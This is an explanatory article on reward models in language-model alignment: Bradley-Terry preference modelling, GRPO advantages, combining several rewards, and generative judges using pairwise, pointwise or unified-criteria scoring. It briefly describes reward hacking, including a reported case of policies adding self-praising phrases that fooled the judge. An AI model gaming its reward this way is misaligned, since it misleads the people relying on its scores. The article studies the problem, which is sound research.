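# Generative reward models and the learned weighting of several rewards in language-model alignment

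## Reward models and training by comparison within a group

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving its outputs a score, called a reward, and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models apply it late in training, once a model can predict text and imitate good answers, to bring its responses closer to what people want, a goal called alignment. A short program can compute the reward for an arithmetic problem, but no such program exists for a letter of condolence or a piece of medical advice, so developers have a second model score the first model's responses. A good letter also has several virtues, so the scoring often produces several numbers, which developers then have to combine into one.

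The language model being trained is called the policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing an action in a given situation. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to language models. The situation is the prompt plus the text the model has written so far, the action is the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the policy is the probability the model gives to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response, which training raises or lowers. The reward usually comes only once, for the finished text. A response sampled during training is called a rollout.

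### What a rule can check

Mathematics and programming suit this kind of training because their answers can be tested automatically. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (Fetanat, 2026) lists the usual checks for mathematics: compare the final answer with a reference character by character, accept any number within a small tolerance, or use algebra software to decide whether two expressions are equal. For code, the usual check is to run the program on test cases. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with rules like these and no learned reward. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

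Rules can also go wrong. Fetanat audited the study's own code checker and found four defects, including a test function that was defined but never called, so programs passed without being run against that test. But people can find and fix a bug like that, because whether a program works is a matter of fact.

Open-ended tasks often have no such fact to check against, or none that is easy to obtain. According to *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026), tasks such as writing a video script have no automatic check of overall quality, impose several requirements at once, and allow many valid responses. Medicine is a harder case than scriptwriting because an answer can be plainly wrong. *Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that whether an answer is correct often depends on the patient's history and test results, that guidelines differ between regions and institutions,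 and that one clinical question may allow several reasonable courses of treatment. A rule can check that the answer contains a table or stays under 200 words, but not whether the advice is sound for this patient. *MAESTRO* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this gap a "reward vacuum".

A language model can judge answers that rules cannot check, though less reliably. Fetanat had two language models judge answers that rules could also check. On mathematics, the judges and the rules nearly agreed. Training had improved the policy by 28 to 33 percentage points, and the five estimates of each trained model's gain differed by at most 1.1 points. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the stronger judge gave models scores about 5 to 9 points higher than they earned when their code was run. No such check exists for stories or advice, so an error of this size could go unnoticed.

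### Learning a reward from preferences

The standard way to obtain a reward for such tasks is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed it for simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people two video clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. In some domains people found this easier than giving a clip an absolute score. A neural network then learned to predict the choices, and its predictions served as the reward. With about an hour of human time, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand.

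OpenAI applied the method to general instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A team of about 40 contractors first wrote example answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. Each comparison is a preference pair: a prompt, the response the labeller preferred (the chosen response) and the other response (the rejected response). OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Finally, OpenAI trained the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A model can also do the labelling. For *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek built 66,000 pairs by having one of its earlier models compare responses. The model compared each pair four times, with the responses in random order,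 and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear difference.

What turns choices into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It supposes that each response A has a score r(A), and that the probability of someone preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points predicts who wins. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. If the chosen response leads by 2, the loss is 0.13 and the pair changes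 the network little. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13 and the pair changes the network much more.

The formula rests on assumptions that the early papers did not state. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) list them in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*: every response has a fixed true value, each annotator sees that value through a personal bias, and the difference between two such biases follows a logistic distribution. The formula clearly has to allow for disagreement, since OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, but disagreement may not take this particular form. Xu and colleagues report that medical experts saw no significant difference in correctness in up to half of the pairs they judged, and the usual training procedure discards such ties.

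Preference data are also sparse. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public chatbot arena, where 130 models were compared more than 1.7 million times, with each model in over 26,000 comparisons on average. A response in a preference dataset is typically compared only once, with one other response. That is too little data to estimate a separate score for each response, so the network has to compute scores from features of the text that recur across the data.

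The Bradley-Terry model predicts preferences only from the difference between two scores, so scores of 2.5 and 0.5 predict the same choices as scores of 102.5 and 100.5. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that one can add any amount to the scores, even a different amount for each prompt, without changing any predicted preference. Preference data therefore do not determine the zero point, and a 7 on one prompt and a 4 on another do not show that the policy did better on the first. To set a zero point, OpenAI shifted its reward model so that the labellers' own example answers averaged zero, which fixes one overall constant but not the separate one for each prompt.

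Since 2022, many reward models have begun to write out an assessment before they give a score. These are called generative reward models. A policy that trains long enough against a learned reward may still find responses that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek did not use learned rewards for reasoning tasks for this reason, and it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage.

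### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Whether training should reinforce a response that scores 5 depends on what the policy usually scores on that prompt. OpenAI used PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which estimates the expected reward with a second network, the critic. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes up a great deal of memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expected reward.

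Suppose someone asks for advice on sleeping better. The policy writes four responses and a reward model scores them 8, 5, 4 and 3 out of 10. The mean is 5. Subtracting it leaves 3, 0, −1 and −2. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread, is the square root of (9 + 0 + 1 + 4) / 4, or about 1.87. Dividing by it gives each response its group-relative advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

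| Response | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage | Effect on its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 1.60 | up strongly |
| B | 5 | 0 | 0 | none |
| C | 4 | −1 | −0.53 | down |
| D | 3 | −2 | −1.07 | down more |

Every token in a response receives that response's advantage. The update makes the tokens of A more probable and those of C and D less probable, each in proportion to its advantage. Two mechanisms keep the policy from changing too much. The algorithm tracks the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability when the policy wrote the response. Once that ratio passes a set limit in the direction the advantage pushes it, the advantage pushes it no further. A separate penalty grows as the policy drifts from a reference model, usually a frozen earlier copy of the policy. The policy then generates new responses, and the cycle repeats. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero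 for 10,400 steps, sampling 16 responses to each of 32 questions at every step.

According to Shen and colleagues, GRPO differs from other related methods that use no critic in that it divides by the standard deviation.

### Only differences within the group count

*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) rewrites the advantage using only differences between rewards. The numerator is the average difference between one response's reward and all the rewards in the group, and the denominator is also computed from pairwise differences. Adding 10 to all four scores in the example, or doubling them, leaves the advantages at 1.60, 0, −0.53 and −1.07. As *DeepSeekMath* notes, this fits well with a reward model trained on comparisons. Bradley-Terry training leaves an unknown constant in the scores for each prompt, but the constant is the same for every response in the group,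 so it cancels.

The same property also causes problems. If the reward model gives all four responses an 8, every advantage is zero and the rewards provide no training signal for that prompt, however good or bad the responses were. A reward model that gives all decent responses the same score is therefore of little use here, even if each score is defensible.

Small differences in score can count as much as large ones. Scores of 5.03, 5.00, 4.99 and 4.98 produce practically the same advantages as 8, 5, 4 and 3. If those hundredths are scoring noise, they push the policy in a random direction as strongly as real differences would.

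A response's advantage also depends on the other responses in its group. Response B, with a score of 5, had an advantage of zero, but in a group with scores of 5, 3, 2 and 2 it would get 1.63. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, work out this effect for rewards that are simply right or wrong. If only one of 16 responses is correct, it gets an advantage of 3.87, whereas if half the group is correct, each correct response gets 1. The large advantage makes sense if the rare success came from good reasoning, but on a multiple-choice question it may well have come from a guess, and the formula gives the same advantage in either case.

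When GRPO uses groups of more than two responses, the spacing of the reward model's scores matters as well as their order. In the example, raising B's score from 5 to 7 leaves the order unchanged but raises B's advantage from 0 to 0.73 and lowers A's from 1.60 to 1.21. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to get the order right. That is true for picking the best of several responses, and Vojnovic and Yun show that it is also true for GRPO with groups of two, where the advantages are always 1 and −1.

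### Several scores for one response

So far each response has had one score. Now suppose someone with a cold asks whether they can take ibuprofen, and a reward model scores each answer for accuracy, clarity and brevity, each from 0 to 1. A long and careful answer might get 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. A short one that leaves out a warning for people with stomach ulcers might get 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. A response's list of scores, with one entry for each objective, is called a reward vector.

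Neither answer scores higher on every quality. In GRPO, the advantage that multiplies the update must be a single number, so someone must decide how to merge each answer's scores into one, a step known as scalarisation. With a plain average, the short answer wins, 0.77 to 0.60. With weights of 0.8 for accuracy and 0.1 for each of the other two qualities, the careful answer wins, 0.81 to 0.65. If the group contains only these two answers, changing the weights reverses the sign of both advantages, and the policy learns to include the warning instead of dropping it.

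Developers of real systems face the same choice. The medical system of Xu and colleagues has separate rewards for correctness, usefulness, clinical guidelines, user feedback and formatting, and combines them into one number before applying GRPO. DeepSeek simply added its rewards together. One of them measured the share of words in the intended language, to stop the model from mixing English and Chinese in its reasoning. This reward made the text more readable but slightly lowered the model's performance. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that developers may want to reward style, consistency or length as well as correctness, even when a rule can check the answer. Developers who train models this way therefore have to decide where the scores come from and how to combine them.

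## Generative reward models: scoring one response or comparing two

The reward model that OpenAI trained in 2022 was a scalar reward model, meaning that it returned only a number. Developers typically build one by taking a language model and replacing the layer that predicts the next token with a layer that outputs a single value. A generative reward model, also called a judge, keeps the original layer, so it can still write text. It reads a prompt and a response, then writes an assessment that includes a score, which a short program extracts.

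*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from a judge that explains its assessment and scores each response from 0 to 10, whereas a scalar model would return only the score. In the first, a user asked for a C++ function that wraps any angle into the range from 0 to 2π. The judge wrote that the method was correct but relied on a constant that some compilers do not define, and gave the response 7.5. In the second, a response to a physics question multiplied two quantities it should have divided, and ended with a different answer from the one it began with. The judge pointed out both faults and gave it 2.

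### What the written assessment adds

A judge can be more accurate if it writes out its reasoning before judging, and this seems to help most on questions that need working out. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) compares judges that reason first with judges trained on the same data to answer at once, using RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two responses. With 7 billion parameters, the judge that reasoned first scored 90.0% on the reasoning questions, compared with 79.5% for the one that answered at once. On the safety questions, reasoning first lowered accuracy from 85.5% to 80.7%, though a 32-billion-parameter judge showed no such loss.

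Developers can also read the assessment to find out why a response scored badly, provided that the text matches the score. Song and colleagues gave GPT-5 2,000 assessments without their scores and had it guess the scores. Its guesses had a correlation of 0.89 with the real ones. The text and the scores therefore agree, but the judge may still have arrived at the scores in a way the text doesn't describe.

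Developers also use language models as judges to compare finished systems, and one model can serve as both judge and reward model. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists the LLM judge as the most common generative reward model. An evaluation leaves the judged model unchanged, whereas training uses the judge's scores to update the policy, which then writes new responses for the same judge. If the judge overrates long answers, an evaluation will be somewhat inaccurate, but a policy in training will learn to write long answers. A verdict such as "A is better than B" is enough for an evaluation, but GRPO needs a number for every response.

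### From untrained judges to trained ones

Researchers first used LLM judges for evaluation. In 2023, researchers found that strong language models, without any training as judges, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as experts agreed with one another. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) tested whether such a judge could replace a scalar reward model. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, a prompt and two responses and had it name the better one. It agreed with the preference labels 52% of the time when it answered immediately, barely better than chance, and 68% of the time when it reasoned first. A scalar reward model trained on 61,000 preference pairs reached 73 to 74%.

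They then trained the judge on the same pairs. The judge wrote out its reasoning many times, and training made reasoning that led to correct verdicts more likely and reasoning that led to wrong ones less likely. The trained judge matched the scalar model at 73.9% and did better than it on tasks unlike the training data. In one example, a user asked for two animal species that live in the ocean. One response was "Dolphin and shark"; the other listed sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained judge praised the longer list, while the trained judge chose the first response because the user had asked for two.

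DeepSeek followed in 2025 with DeepSeek-GRM, a judge that writes its own principles for an evaluation before applying them. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *J1* that DeepSeek trained it on 1.27 million judging examples and then used reinforcement learning on another 237,000. They also used reinforcement learning to train their own judge, J1, but on only 22,000 preference pairs, all synthetic. J1 received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Each verdict can be checked against the label for the better response, even when the task, such as judging a poem, has no checkable answer.

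### One response, two, or the whole set

A pairwise judge reads two responses to a prompt and decides which is better. A listwise judge reads a whole set of responses and ranks them or scores each one. A pointwise judge reads a single response and scores it. These categories depend on what the judge reads rather than what it writes. One version of J1 reads two responses and gives each a score, but it is still a pairwise judge because either score may depend on the other response.

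Most generative reward models are pairwise, partly because of the available data. Hu, He and colleagues (*CE-RM*, 2026) note that nearly all public preference data consist of pairs, which developers can produce automatically and in bulk. To make pairs for J1, for example, Whitehouse and colleagues had a model answer a distorted version of the user's request and used the result as the rejected response. Scores for single responses require careful, more expensive human annotation. Two later methods, IRPM and CE-RM, avoid the need for these scores by training pointwise judges on pairs.

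Direct comparison also makes small differences easier to see. Someone who reads two cover letters on separate days might give each a 7, but someone who reads them side by side will notice that only one mentions the job's main requirement. Whitehouse and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained pairwise and pointwise judges on the same pairs: the pairwise judge's scores for the better and worse responses were further apart. However, the advantage in accuracy seems small. When Song and colleagues trained both kinds of judge on the same data, the pairwise judge averaged 77.7% on two benchmarks and the pointwise judge 77.1%.

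### How many judgements a group needs

A straightforward way to turn pairwise verdicts into rewards is to compare every response with every other and use each response's share of wins as its reward. This takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n responses, so a group of 100 requires 4,950 comparisons, while a pointwise judge would produce only 100 scores. *Reward Reasoning Model* instead converts the wins and losses into Elo ratings, which it uses as rewards.

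Several shortcuts need fewer comparisons:

| Method | Judgements for n responses | n = 8 | n = 100 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | n(n − 1)/2 | 28 | 4,950 | a rating for each response |
| Three opponents each | 3n − 6 | 18 | 294 | an estimated rating for each response |
| Knockout tournament | n − 1 | 7 | 99 | the winner |
| One shared reference | n − 1 | 7 | 99 | each response compared with the reference |
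| Pointwise | n | 8 | 100 | a score for each response |
| Listwise | 1, but very long | 1 | 1 | a ranking or a score for each response |

In a knockout tournament, each comparison eliminates one response, so 100 responses need 99 comparisons, in seven rounds. Song and colleagues give a higher estimate of roughly n log n comparisons, which is the number needed to sort the whole list. A knockout does not sort the list, because half the responses are eliminated in the first round, and the second-best may be among them if it meets the best. *Reward Reasoning Model* therefore uses knockouts only to pick the best of several responses.

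Comparing every response with one reference gives each a result, but if the reference is very good, all the others lose and get the same reward. A judge that outputs a probability avoids this, because two losing responses can still receive different rewards. Mahan and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the probability into a difference in scores. If p is the probability that a response is better than the reference, its score minus the reference's score equals log(p / (1 − p)). All the rewards still depend on one reference, and Song and colleagues note that the work proposing this shortcut did not measure how much accuracy it loses.

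*Reasoning Arena* (2026) describes a compromise in which, as soon as the policy finishes a response, the judge compares it with three that are already complete. The win rate alone would overrate a response that happened to face weak opponents, so the method fits a Bradley-Terry model to the results, which accounts for the opponents' strength.

Developers can also train with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs only pairwise verdicts, not scores, because it makes the chosen response in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) applies DPO to pairwise judges' verdicts on the policy's own new responses. The number of comparisons grows quadratically only when a method such as GRPO needs a score for each response in a group.

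Song and colleagues timed three reward models built on the same 32-billion-parameter model and run on the same hardware. The scalar model took 133 seconds per training step, their pointwise judge 210 and a pairwise judge 560. Training the policy took 38 hours with the scalar model, 47 with the pointwise judge and 108 with the pairwise judge. The pointwise judge therefore saved 61 hours of policy training compared with the pairwise one. It had taken 22 hours longer to train, so the net saving was 39 hours on the first run and would grow if developers used the judge again.

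### Verdicts that contradict each other

Suppose a pairwise judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A scalar or pointwise model cannot produce this cycle within one set of scores, because A's score would have to be higher than itself. The pairwise judge of Mahan and colleagues can, because they deliberately dropped the assumption that each response has its own score.

A cycle need not be a mistake. Take three answers to the earlier question about ibuprofen, ranked on three qualities:

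| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

A judge that prefers whichever answer is better on two of the three qualities will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. It applies the same sensible rule each time, but the rule doesn't specify how much clarity or brevity would make up for a loss of accuracy.

The result then depends on how developers turn these verdicts into rewards. If the judge compares every pair, each answer wins once, so all three get the same reward and give GRPO no training signal. In a knockout, whichever answer skips the first round wins. If every answer is compared with A, C comes first and B last, but if B is the shared reference, A comes first and C last.

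Pairwise judges can be inconsistent even with only two responses, because their verdict can change with the order of the responses. Whitehouse and colleagues tested this on pairs of answers that a rule could check, and their 70-billion-parameter pairwise judge changed its verdict on 21.9% of pairs when they swapped the order. Their pointwise judge of the same size scores one response at a time, so order cannot affect it, but it gave both answers the same score in 13.7% of pairs. They counted the pairwise judge as correct on a pair only if it chose the better answer in both orders, and the pointwise judge only if it scored the better answer higher. The pointwise judge was correct on 65.0% of pairs and the pairwise judge on 61.2%.

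That measure counts every reversal and every tie as an error. If a coin toss settled them instead, both judges would be right about 72% of the time, so the pointwise judge is not clearly better at telling good answers from bad ones. Its advantage is that a tie is visible after judging each response once, whereas a reversal is visible only after running the comparison a second time in the other order.

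Listwise judges have a similar weakness, since their scores can shift when the set of responses changes. A judge might give the sleep advice in response B a 5 when it reads it beside an excellent answer, and a 7 when that answer is missing. If every remaining score rises by 2, GRPO's advantages stay the same. The shift causes problems for GRPO when the missing answer changes the gap between B and C, or their order. It also causes problems when the group is too large to judge at once, because a 7 from one batch may then mean the same as a 5 from another.

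### Ties and how to break them

Suppose the judge that gave the C++ function 7.5 gives the same score to another response, whose code handles every compiler but whose explanation is muddled. The two responses may be equally good, or one may be better by less than the scale can show. GRPO gives them the same advantage either way. A pairwise judge that isn't allowed to declare a tie, like the one in *Reward Reasoning Model*, would have to choose between them. That helps if one is better, but if they are equally good, the choice is a guess that is still used in training as a real preference.

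Pointwise judges often produce ties because they use few distinct scores. Song and colleagues let their judge give any score from 0.0 to 10.0, but their instructions reserve 6 to 8 for responses that are mostly helpful with minor issues, a description that fits many responses. The judge gave both responses the same score in 8.2% of benchmark pairs, whereas only about 1% would have tied if its scores had been spread evenly over the 101 values with one decimal place. One response in each of these pairs was labeled as better. Responses that one policy writes to the same prompt may well be more alike, which would make ties more common in training.

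A finer scale does not solve the problem. Hu and colleagues tried steps of 0.1 and found that the scores often stopped matching the evidence in the assessment. A judge can explain why a response that omits a warning deserves a 6 rather than an 8, but a reason to give 7.3 rather than 7.4 is hard to find. The team settled on half points, which allow 21 scores.

Averaging several judgements of each response works better. A judge samples its text, so it can score the same response 7.5 one time and 8 the next. If one response gets 7.5, 8, 7.5 and 8, and another gets 7.5, 7, 7.5 and 7.5, their averages are 7.75 and 7.375, although the first judgements alone would have tied. Song and colleagues cut the share of ties from 8.2% to 2.3% with two judgements per response. With eight, ties fell to 0.47% and average accuracy rose from 77.2% to 81.4%. The researchers had already counted each tie as half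 right, so breaking every tie correctly could have added only about 4 points, and averaging must also have corrected some wrong rankings.

Some differences between average scores are due to chance. If the scores for a response typically vary by half a point from one judgement to the next, the averages of two equally good responses, each judged eight times, will typically differ by about a quarter of a point. When a whole group of responses is that close, GRPO will update the policy mostly on noise, whereas tied scores would have left it unchanged.

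Averaging several judgements of each response also reduces the number of judgements saved by not comparing pairs. Judging each of 100 responses eight times takes 800 judgements, still far fewer than the 4,950 comparisons needed to cover every pair. But DeepSeek used groups of 16 for R1-Zero, and judging each of 16 responses eight times takes 128 judgements, slightly more than the 120 comparisons that cover every pair. Judging each response twice takes only 32, and in tests by Song and colleagues, two judgements per response were enough to remove most of the ties.

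## Judging every response by the same criteria

A pointwise judge reads one response at a time, so it may hold each one to a different standard. For example, it could give one answer a 7 mostly for accuracy and the next a 7 mostly for style. To prevent this, Hu and colleagues have their judge write a list of "unified criteria" from the prompt alone, then apply the same list to every response.

### Three procedures

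Hu and colleagues compare three procedures for a pointwise judge, r_θ. In each procedure, the judge reads a prompt x and one response y_i, and generates an assessment e_i that contains the score s_i. The symbol ~ means that the judge generates the text on the left after reading the text in the brackets.

| Procedure | Formula | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Direct evaluation | e_i ~ r_θ(x, y_i) | The judge reads the prompt and the response, then assesses the response. |
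| Response-dependent criteria | c_i, e_i ~ r_θ(x, y_i) | The judge reads the prompt and the response, writes criteria c_i, then assesses the response by them. |
| Unified criteria | c ~ r_θ(x), then e_i ~ r_θ(x, y_i, c) | The judge reads only the prompt and writes criteria c, then assesses each response by them. |

Response-dependent criteria carry the subscript i because every response gets its own list. Unified criteria have no subscript because there is only one list.

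Take the earlier question from someone with a cold who wants to know whether they can take ibuprofen. The long answer warns people with stomach ulcers, and the short one does not. A judge might proceed like this:

| | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Response-dependent criteria | correct; covers the main risks; well organised | correct; gets to the point; easy to follow |
| Score | 8 | 8 |
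| Unified criteria | correct; says who should not take ibuprofen; easy to follow | correct; says who should not take ibuprofen; easy to follow |
| Score | 8 | 5 |

With response-dependent criteria, the judge's list for a short answer includes getting to the point but nothing about the missing warning. The short answer loses three points for that omission under unified criteria, which gives GRPO a difference in reward to learn from.

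### The argument for unified criteria

The argument has three premises: training compares responses to the same prompt, the comparison is fair only if every response is judged by the same standard, and criteria that depend on the response differ between responses.

GRPO compares responses with each other. In the earlier example, four answers about sleep scored 8, 5, 4 and 3. Suppose the judge writes more lenient criteria for response C and gives it a 6 instead of a 4. C's advantage rises from −0.53 to 0.28, so training makes C more probable instead of less. A's advantage falls from 1.60 to 1.39, although A's own score is the same. If the judge had raised all four scores by the same amount, the advantages would not have changed.

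Changing the criteria can change both the scores and the ranking of responses. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a rubric, meaning a list of weighted criteria for one task, three times for each of 100 programming tasks. A judge then gave each proposed code change a score from 0 to 1, the weighted share of the criteria it met. When the judge scored the same code again under the same rubric, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.020, compared with 0.081 under a new rubric for the same task. The order of the candidates also changed more under a new rubric. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, agreement was 0.96 when the judge reused a rubric and about 0.74 when the rubric was new.

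Code that solved the task scored 0.32 higher on average than code that did not, so a new rubric would seldom make bad code score higher than good code. But it could easily reverse the ranking of two responses of similar quality, and responses from one policy are often similar. Gerek and colleagues conclude that scores are comparable only under the same rubric.

The model wrote these rubrics without seeing the code they would be used on, yet its criteria still changed from one attempt to the next. Writing criteria from the prompt alone therefore does not make them the same for every response unless the judge writes them once and reuses them. A shared rubric also does not guarantee a correct ranking. All three sets of rubrics were about equally good at ranking working code above failing code, but they often disagreed about the order of particular candidates.

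A judge may also fail to apply the criteria it has. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for medical conversations without changing the responses. A judge applying the criteria should usually have reversed its verdict, but the judge did so in only 16.8% of cases with one model's responses and 32.2% with another's. Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been right, since a response that never mentions a dose meets neither "gives the correct dose" nor "gives a wrong dose". Even so, the low rates suggest that judges often rely on a general impression of the response.

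The remaining premise is that response-dependent criteria vary between responses. Gerek and colleagues' findings imply that they vary somewhat by chance. Variation in the response's favour, as in the ibuprofen example, would be worse. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *RIGHTDIFF* of a similar problem in pairwise judging, where a model that sees both responses while writing criteria often picks ones that justify a preference it already has. This is plausible, but neither they nor Hu and colleagues measure how much criteria shift to suit a response.

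A judge that applies the same criteria to every response may still weight them differently. Hu and colleagues' judge scores each criterion from 0 to 5, then chooses the overall score itself, taking into account the importance it assigns to each criterion. It may therefore give accuracy more weight in one response than in another.

### A test with Qwen3-Max

Hu and colleagues tried the three procedures with Qwen3-Max, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They used three benchmarks, which differ in how many responses they provide for each prompt:

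| Benchmark | Responses per prompt | Direct evaluation | Response-dependent criteria | Unified criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2 | 90.0% | 90.3% | 90.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 4 | 76.7% | 78.8% | 79.8% |
| RM-Bench | 6 | 79.8% | 81.5% | 83.0% |

Unified criteria beat response-dependent ones by 0.3 points on RewardBench, 1.0 on RewardBench 2 and 1.5 on RM-Bench. Hu and colleagues attribute the growing gain to the number of responses. There is good reason to expect this effect on RewardBench 2, where a judge typically has to score one good response above three bad ones. Overrating any of the three makes the judge fail, so each additional response adds another chance of failure. Unified criteria also removed a growing share of the remaining errors, about 3% on RewardBench, 5% on RewardBench 2 and 8% on RM-Bench, so the trend isn't just a result of RewardBench having little room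 for improvement.

However, the benchmarks also differ in content. RewardBench is older and easier, RewardBench 2 uses harder and more realistic requests, and RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices subtle errors and ignores style. A judge that has not yet seen an attractively formatted response is less likely to make formatting one of its criteria. That could help on RM-Bench even with only two responses per prompt. Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying the number of responses on a single benchmark.

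The instructions to the judge differed too. For unified criteria, Hu and colleagues asked for a short but complete list, without overlaps and with the most important criteria first. They didn't ask for any of this when the judge wrote criteria for a particular response, so part of the gain may come from better lists. The gains are also small. One point on RewardBench 2 is roughly 19 of its 1,865 prompts. The study gives some support to sharing criteria across responses, but it can't show how much of the gain that accounts for.

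### What the judge cannot foresee

A judge that writes criteria before seeing any response may leave out one that matters. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric's only criterion is that the response mentions limewater turning milky. Two responses mention this and get full marks, although one adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds that the milky substance dissolves slightly in acid, which is true but irrelevant.

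The problem can grow during training because the criteria stay fixed while the policy changes. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey of reward models that use rubrics, warns that fixed criteria may become incomplete or easy to exploit. Rezaei and colleagues mention policies that learned to praise their own answers with phrases like "the following advice is the most relevant". These phrases often fooled the judge, and someone writing criteria for a question about limewater would be unlikely to think of forbidding them.

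Hu and colleagues deal with this by letting the judge add an item called "Other Point(s)", under which it can reward or penalise anything the criteria do not cover. In the limewater example, it could credit the useful remark and penalise the irrelevant one. But the judge makes these adjustments separately for each response, so it may penalise an irrelevant remark in one but not a similar remark in another. The more it relies on these adjustments, the less it judges the responses by the same standard. The test with Qwen3-Max included this item only in the unified procedure, so the measured gain also includes the item's effect.

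Another way to fill the gaps is to let the model see some responses before it writes the criteria, and then judge every response by the same list. *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics that a model wrote from the prompt alone with rubrics it wrote with a sample answer of its own in view. In both cases, every response was judged by the same rubric. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the sample answer raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 52.3% to 64.4%. A policy trained with GRPO on rubrics written with the sample answer in view scored 62.0 on a set of open-ended tasks, compared with 60.0 for rubrics from the prompt alone and 57.8 before training. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) likewise found that training with checklists based on candidate responses produced better policies on two of three benchmarks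 and equally good ones on the third.

Fu and colleagues then had the model write criteria in five roles, including user, domain expert and educator, and pooled them, which raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 to 74.5%. In one example, a user asked for an analysis of the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ. A rubric written from a single viewpoint gave one of its highest weights to listing all the companies. The pooled rubric instead rewarded saying that this was impractical and narrowing the task.

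Rezaei and colleagues update the criteria during training. At each step, a language model compares eight pairs of responses to a prompt, each with one response from the current policy and one from an earlier version. It turns differences that the existing rubric misses into new criteria, removes duplicates, and adds the rest to the rubric for the whole group. Scores from different steps are therefore not comparable, but GRPO compares responses only within a group. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares a policy's answers with those of a reference model, the win rate was 46.4% after training with fixed rubrics written by people and 55.0% with the updated ones. It was 48.1% when the new criteria came from single responses instead of pairs.

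These results favour a shared list of criteria, but not one written without looking at any response.

### ReVeR: criteria from the task

Two methods from late 2026 take opposite positions on this question. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) presents ReVeR, a pointwise judge that writes its criteria from the prompt alone. Liu and Wang argue that criteria based on a comparison of responses may leave out any requirement that all of them meet or all of them miss. Such a requirement doesn't distinguish between the responses in that group, but it will matter once the policy writes a response that differs on it.

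ReVeR divides its criteria into hard rules, which a response either meets or fails, and principles, which it can meet to some degree. The judge gives 0 or 1 for each hard rule and 0 to 100 for each principle. The total score is

S = (number of hard rules met) + (sum of principle scores) / (101 × number of principles)

The second part is always below 1, so meeting one more hard rule outweighs any difference in how well the responses follow the principles. If all the responses in a group meet the same number of hard rules, their advantages depend only on how well they follow the principles.

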